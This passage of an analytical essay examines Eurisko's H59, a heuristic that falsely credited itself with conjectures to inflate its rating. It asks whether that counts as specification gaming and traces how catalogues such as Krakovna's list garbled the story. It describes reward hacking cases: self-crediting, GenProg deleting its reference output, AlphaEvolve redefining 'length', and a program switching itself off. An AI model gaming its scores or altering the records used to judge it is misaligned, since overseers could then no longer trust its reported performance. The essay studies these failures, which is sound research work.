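To include it, one has to find a measure by which it did well. The best candidate is accuracy. Eurisko kept performance records for the prohibitions it learned from the failure of H12', and it may have treated other negative rules in the same way. Suppose that it had made 100 heuristics, that 11 of them were good, and that it scored a rule by how often its verdicts on them were right. Compare the elimination rule with a careful rule that judges each heuristic separately and is right about 80 per cent of the good ones and 80 per cent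 of the bad ones:

| Rule | Correct verdicts out of 100 | Good heuristics kept out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Condemn everything | 89 | 0 |
| Judge each one | 80 | About 9 |

The elimination rule gets the higher score even though it destroys everything of value. If Eurisko scored it this way, this would be a clear case of specification gaming, because the rule would have exploited a measure that ignored how much damage each mistake did.

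Another possible measure is the average Worth of all the heuristics. If Eurisko had 50 human-written rules with an average Worth of 600 and 12 machine-made ones with an average of 400, deleting the second group would help:

average before = (50 × 600 + 12 × 400) / 62 ≈ 561

average after = 600

A program that tried to raise this average would have a reason to delete its own discoveries, including any good ones among them.

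Both arguments show how a measure could have rewarded the rule, but there is no evidence that one did. Eurisko rated units one at a time, and Lenat mentions no target for their average. He also does not say that the elimination rule had a high Worth or gained anything from its decisions. The rule was deleted early, so it had little time to build up a record.

Overgeneralization is a simpler explanation. Eurisko had already drawn overly broad prohibitions from one bad edit to H12. If it made the elimination rule because its own rules did worse on average than human-written ones, according to a later retelling, it overgeneralized in the same way. Goal misgeneralization also extends a pattern from past experience too far, but it involves a goal instilled by training, whereas Eurisko's rule was an explicit instruction. A log showing that the rule's Worth had risen because of its verdicts would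 be a reason to reconsider specification gaming.

### Whether gaming needs intent

H59 was a short piece of Lisp code and had no intentions. Johnson's remark about cheating was a metaphor, as his words "in effect" indicate. If specification gaming required an intention to exploit the measure, H59 would not qualify.

The definitions do not require a program to know that its behavior is undesirable. Krakovna and colleagues' definition refers to the designer's intentions, and Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues refer to those of developers and users. Dharna and colleagues make this point about programs that learned to play NetHack, a game whose goal is to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon and return. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring programs stayed near the top of the dungeon and killed monsters for points. They "did not know that this behavior was undesirable", since points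 were the only feedback they had received.

Everitt and colleagues define an agent as having an "instrumental goal" to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its observed reward. They leave open whether exploiting such a goal takes advanced reasoning. H59 fits this definition without any inner aim, because it could write its name and doing so raised its rating.

Researchers also use the term for evolutionary search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that reward hacking is a frequent problem with AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and an evaluation function scores them. One user found that it had created a new type of list and changed the meaning of "length". The language model may have had some understanding of what it was doing, whereas H59 had none. But the evaluation function would have given the code the same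 score if a random edit had produced it.

Intent still matters for predicting whether a system will look for another loophole once a programmer has closed the first. A model that has learned how its work is graded may do so. H59 could only repeat the same exploit, and Eurisko would have needed another chance edit to find a new one.

### How much selection the definition needs

Several definitions, including that of Skalse and colleagues, require some process of optimization. *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, a talk about a later attempt at a formal definition, also starts from optimizing a flawed objective. If H59 was a lucky mutation that Lenat happened to notice, it may not have resulted from optimization.

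The forum post *Confusion around the term reward hacking* distinguishes two meanings of the term. In "misspecified-reward exploitation", training reinforces an undesired behaviour because it scores well. In "task gaming", a model cheats on a task that someone has described to it, which can happen without a faulty training reward. H59 had no task description, so only the first meaning could apply. The post adds that one cannot diagnose misspecified-reward exploitation from behaviour alone, because it depends on the reward the system was trained on.

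Behaviour that arose by chance can still count as specification gaming if the measure of success then promoted it. Learning by trial and error also depends on chance, since a program has to try something before training can make it more likely to repeat what scored well. The boat in CoastRunners, for example, had to come across the lagoon of reappearing targets before training could favour going back there.

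Even a mild preference for high scores can have a large effect. Suppose that one random heuristic in 1,000 is self-crediting, that such a rule always gets the top rating, and that Eurisko makes 300 heuristics. These numbers are invented, though the last is close to Lenat's count of heuristics about heuristics. Then

chance that the top-rated rule is self-crediting = 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.26

A rule picked without regard to its rating would be self-crediting one time in 1,000. Favouring the top rating makes a self-crediting rule about 260 times as likely to get the attention, even though every rule arose by chance.

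Eurisko favoured high ratings when it set priorities and chose which rule to run first. Lenat did too, since he examined H59 because of its high Worth. A rule that put its name on low-rated conjectures might have gone unnoticed and unpublished.

There is no evidence of the stronger kind of selection, in which a behaviour spreads or improves over many rounds because it scores well. Lenat does not mention earlier versions of H59 that signed less effectively or later copies that inherited the trick. H59 is therefore a clear case under definitions based only on the behaviour and its score, such as Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues'. It is a weaker case under definitions that require optimization, because the rating promoted H59 but may have had no part in creating it.

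### What a single case can establish

We cannot tell from H59 how often Eurisko's heuristics gamed their ratings. Nobody knows how many heuristics Lenat checked, and he looked at this one because its score stood out. Even if he had checked 300 thoroughly and found only this one, that result would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.01 to 1.8 per cent.

His wording slightly suggests that there were more. His remark that such tricks "turned out" to be hard to prevent could mean that he tried several remedies and saw other rules get around them, or equally that he only thought the problem through.

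Evidence of a tendency requires repeated trials and a comparison. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested language models in eight settings where they could score highly by doing something unintended. They compared four pairs of models. In each pair, the second model was made from the first by further training that included reinforcement learning on reasoning, and it gamed its tasks between 32 and 170 per cent more often. An equivalent test of Eurisko would run the program many times with the rules able to access the credit record and many times without, then count the highly rated rules that had contributed nothing.

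If Lenat's description is accurate, however, H59 alone is enough to show that a rule can exploit its own rating without understanding it, and that the program does not have to be sophisticated. A programmer in 1981 might have assumed that either was impossible.

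## How catalogues retell the Eurisko episodes

The best-known catalogue of specification gaming describes H59 in one sentence and cites Johnson's article instead of Lenat's paper. Each writer who passed the story on shortened or reworded it. Most of the changes are harmless, but a few alter what H59 seems to be an example of.

### From Lenat's paper to Krakovna's list

Lenat's paper came out in 1983 and Johnson's article in August 1984. The story reached AI safety researchers about thirty years later, through Stuart Armstrong's *Examples of AI's behaving badly*, a mid-2010s post on the LessWrong forum. Armstrong collected past cases to prompt thought about how AI systems could misbehave. His paragraph on Eurisko, headed "Algorithms claiming credit in Eurisko", repeats Johnson's text almost word for word.

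Armstrong's copy leaves out the passage's first sentence, which introduces the faults as ordinary bugs, and its last, which is Johnson's remark about cheating. It keeps Johnson's sentence about "mutant" heuristics that trigger themselves. Because the heading is about claiming credit, a reader could easily take these looping rules and the self-crediting rule for the same thing.

In 2018 Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at Google DeepMind, merged several such collections into a master list. She announced it in *Specification gaming examples in AI* (2018) and thanked Catherine Olsson, among others, for contributing. Simonite (2018), in Wired, described Olsson as a Google researcher who kept her own "private zoo of AI bugs".

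*Specification Gaming Examples*, a copy of Krakovna's list from April 2024, has two entries on Eurisko. The entry on H59, "Eurisko - authorship", lists Johnson's article as the original source, credits Olsson and Armstrong, and links to Armstrong's post. Olsson probably found the example in that post and passed it on, but it is unclear who wrote the entry's one-sentence description.

Neither link leads directly to Lenat's account. Johnson's article gives the details of the 1983 paper only in the caption to a drawing of EnergyGun, and the caption misprints the year as 1883.

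### The "game-playing agent"

In the list's version, a "game-playing agent" earns points by falsely naming itself as the author of "high-value items". LessWrong's reference page on Eurisko gives another version.

| Account | What took the credit | For what | Setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenat | H59, a heuristic | New conjectures | Eurisko's study of heuristics |
| Johnson | A heuristic | New concepts | "One run" |
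| Krakovna's list | A game-playing agent | High-value items | A game |
| LessWrong | A heuristic | Other heuristics | The wargame |

The words "game-playing agent" are the list's most misleading change, because they suggest a program that plays a game and cheats by fooling the people who score it. H59 was one rule inside Eurisko, and its points were Eurisko's own rating of how useful that rule had been. As Lenat described it, the false credit gave Eurisko wrong information about one of its own parts. Eurisko as a whole gained nothing from this, and if anything its search got worse.

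The mention of a game probably came from Johnson's article, since Armstrong's paragraph on Eurisko doesn't include one. Johnson opens with the wargame tournament and explains that more and more MyCreator slots held the names of heuristics as Eurisko played. Someone condensing the article could have assumed that the self-crediting rule arose in the same runs. The LessWrong page also puts the rule in a paragraph about the wargame. The rule may have arisen during those runs, since Lenat doesn't date H59, but H59 still wouldn't have been playing the game, and it didn't get its rating by winning battles.

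In the LessWrong page's version, the rule adds its name to other useful heuristics instead of conjectures. If that were true, the damage would have been worse, because the false credits would have corrupted the records of the discoveries that mattered most to Lenat. The page also adds that the credit caused the rule to be used more often, which is at least plausible.

Several of the remaining changes are fair paraphrases. "Author" is close enough to both Lenat's "discoverers" and Johnson's "creator", and "points" is a reasonable word for Worth. One encyclopedia account gives H59 the highest possible "fitness", when its Worth was 999 out of 1000, too small a difference to matter. The same account fairly calls the rule "parasitic" and says that it took "partial credit", which is closer to Lenat's wording than Johnson's is.

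"Fitness" is a less apt word because it comes from genetic algorithms. A genetic algorithm keeps a population of candidate solutions, scores each with a fitness function, and makes new candidates by altering and combining the best. Readers could easily mistake Eurisko for a genetic algorithm, since Krakovna's list has many entries about such programs and Johnson compared Eurisko's method to genetic evolution.

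The comparison to a genetic algorithm is partly right. Lenat writes that Eurisko's mutations were random when it began designing fleets. It then found patterns, such as that more armour was better, and turned them into heuristics that limited which mutations it tried next. An ordinary genetic algorithm does not record why a design won.

The larger difference is that Eurisko's rules wrote the records used to score them. In a genetic algorithm, the fitness function is normally separate from the population, so candidates can exploit its flaws but not change the records it reads. Calling Eurisko a genetic algorithm therefore hides the feature that made H59 possible.

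One genetic algorithm on the list did have this weakness. GenProg, a program for repairing faulty software, tested a repaired program by comparing its output with a stored file of correct output. One of its repairs deleted the file and produced no output, so the comparison found no difference. This repair resembles H59 more closely than most of the list's game-playing examples do, because both depended on changing the data used to judge them. The list has no column for this distinction, so readers have to infer it from descriptions that are often a single sentence long.

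### The "stationary and defenseless" fleet

The second entry, "Eurisko - fleet", is about the wargame and credits Haym Hirsh. According to the entry, Eurisko won two years in a row by exploiting loopholes, for example by building very many "stationary and defenseless ships". It names Lenat (1983) as the author but gives the title and address of Johnson's article. Both sources contradict the entry's description of the ships.

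In 1981 most of Eurisko's 96 ships were slow and heavily armoured, with agility slightly above the minimum and about 50 weapon batteries each. In 1982 most of the ships were very fast and had no armour. The entry combines the low speed of the 1981 fleet with the missing armour of the 1982 fleet. The 1981 fleet did include slow, unarmoured hulks, but only about two. Their sole purpose was to hit small, agile ships that nothing else could hit, and most of the battles did not require them.

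It is easy to see how the ships got this reputation, because Eurisko lost a great many of them. Lenat gives the course of a typical battle against a fleet of 20 large ships:

| Exchanges of fire | Eurisko's ships left | Opponent's ships left |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96 | 20 |
| 1 | 81 | 15 |
| 2 | 70 | 11 |
| 4 | 46 | 1 |

By then Eurisko had lost 50 ships and its opponent 19. The word "stationary" may have come from Malcolm Gladwell's 2009 *New Yorker* account of the tournament, or from a summary of it.

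The mistake does not affect the entry's main claim, since Lenat called Eurisko's discoveries loopholes. The repair rule would have been a better example. The 1981 rules let a player withdraw damaged ships and repair them, and Eurisko's fleet had one small ship that was almost impossible to hit. Lenat explained to his opponent in the final that, if Eurisko were losing, this ship could hold the front line alone while the rest of the fleet withdrew for repairs. The battle could effectively restart as many times as necessary. The opponent made some calculations and surrendered, and the organizers banned repairs for the following year.

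It is harder to say whether the fleets belong on the list at all, because Krakovna wanted only behaviour that is clearly a hack and the fleets did what Lenat wanted. They qualify only if the relevant intentions are those of the wargame's designers. AI Impacts' *Examples of AI systems producing unconventional solutions* (2018), a parallel catalogue, is broader, covering unexpected solutions that come from either a badly specified goal or successful optimization. The fleets would fit easily in the second category.

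### Lost in the short versions

Johnson does not mention the protected meta-level, so the writers who relied on him did not learn of it. Armstrong's paragraph, the list's entry and the LessWrong page all omit it. The encyclopedia account that calls H59 parasitic mentions it but overstates the result by saying that the protected code "fixed" the bug, since Lenat does not report how well it worked.

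The most serious omission is the remedy. Without it, a reader may attribute H59's behavior to a poor scoring formula instead of the rules' access to Eurisko's code.

All of these versions also omit the story of the rule against machine-made heuristics, which spread separately through Forsyth's 1984 chapter on expert systems. The omission is reasonable in a list of specification gaming, since there is no evidence that the rule benefited from its verdicts.

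A similar story appears in a comment under Armstrong's post. The commenter recalled that Lenat would leave Eurisko running at night and find in the morning that it had shut itself off. It kept creating a heuristic that doing nothing was better than doing something wrong, until Lenat added code that the program could not access. The commenter gives no source. They may have misremembered Lenat's paper and attached the protected code to the wrong malfunction, or they may be recalling a separate episode that Lenat described elsewhere.

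If this episode happened, it would be a better example of specification gaming than the elimination rule. A program that loses points for mistakes but not for inactivity can get a perfect record by stopping. But a story that fits the lesson so neatly needs better evidence than an unsourced recollection, because people have a reason to repeat it whether or not it is true.

The short versions also leave out that the evidence for H59 comes from Lenat alone. If he misunderstood or misremembered the rule, every later account is wrong too, so additional retellings don't make the episode more certain.

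There is a similar problem with the well-known story of a neural network that supposedly learned to recognize tanks in photographs but had really learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Commenters on Armstrong's post wondered whether it was an urban legend. One traced it to a video of the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which the difference between the photographs came from how two rolls of film had been developed, but then doubted whether the story began with Minsky. The H59 story is better documented, because the person who first reported it built the program and published his account within a few years.

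### What a list of examples can measure

Krakovna gathered her examples from existing lists and invited readers to submit more through a form. This is a good way to find many kinds of failure, but it cannot show how common they are. The number of entries to expect from some type of system is roughly

entries = runs × share that game the objective × chance of notice × chance of submission

Suppose that people notice one case of gaming in ten and submit one in ten of those they notice. A system that games its objective once in 1,000 runs would produce one entry from 100,000 runs, while a system that does so once in ten runs would produce one from 1,000. The list would then show one entry for each system, even though the second is a hundred times as prone to gaming. The list also leaves out systems that did what their designers wanted.

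The number of entries also depends on how the compiler divides up each case. Eurisko has two entries, and Karl Sims's simulated creatures of 1994 have three, for clapping, falling over and twitching. At least 11 entries credit a single earlier collection, so they also reflect what its editors happened to hear about.

An entry can also circulate widely and still be wrong. Armstrong included a case from the video game Elite Dangerous, in which computer-controlled ships appeared with absurdly powerful weapons. The game's publisher had already blamed a networking issue in the statement he quoted, and a commenter later found a programmer's explanation of the bug and no sign that any learning was involved. Wired's *Algorithms Acting Out* nevertheless presents the case as one of algorithms exploiting flaws in the rules to invent weapons.

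A catalogue can still show that a type of failure is possible if at least one of its examples is sound. One reader of Krakovna's post called the examples a "proof of concept" of something going wrong, and another called such records really valuable "insofar as" they are accurate. H59 is a good enough example for this purpose, although its entry is poorly worded.

### The lesson each compiler draws

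In a follow-up post, *The many ways AIs behave badly*, Armstrong stressed that agents already misbehave in these ways, so the concern is not just a theoretical argument about a future superintelligence. Krakovna blamed poorly specified objectives. Olsson similarly told Simonite, "Today's algorithms do what you say, not what you meant".

H59 supports Armstrong's point without difficulty. It fits the other two less well, because a better-written objective would not have stopped it.

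The wording can also matter outside research. The University of Oxford's *When AI Goes Bad*, an in-progress set of case studies, points out that many codes of ethics, regulations and laws develop in response to past failings. Which events people class as failings, and how they describe them, can therefore influence the rules. The list's version of H59 might lead to a rule requiring developers to test their scoring formulas, while Lenat's might lead to one requiring them to keep a system from writing to the records that determine its score.

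### Collections that leave Eurisko out

Those 11 entries come from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), an earlier collection of anecdotes from researchers in artificial life and evolutionary computing. Eurisko is probably not in it, since neither of the list's Eurisko entries credits the paper and the program did not belong to either field.

Dharna and colleagues wrote their 2026 collection as a sequel and widened the scope to machine learning in general. None of its 26 anecdotes is about Eurisko, and Lenat does not appear in its references. Krakovna, one of the compilers, knew of the program.

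Their method may explain the omission. They wanted to replace researchers' word-of-mouth stories with accounts they could check, so they asked for submissions through their networks and social media, and contacted some researchers directly. Of the 26 anecdotes, 16 are new to the collection, and for some of the others they asked the original researchers for clarification or more detail. They could still have used Lenat's paper, as they used other published accounts, but he died in 2023, and nobody could have asked him which record H59 added its name to or what its code looked like.

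Eurisko's age and design may also have counted against it. Most of the collection concerns neural networks and reinforcement learning, although the call for anecdotes was open to any type of AI. The collection takes new submissions through a public repository, so a former colleague of Lenat's who watched H59 run could still send in the first account that does not depend on Lenat.
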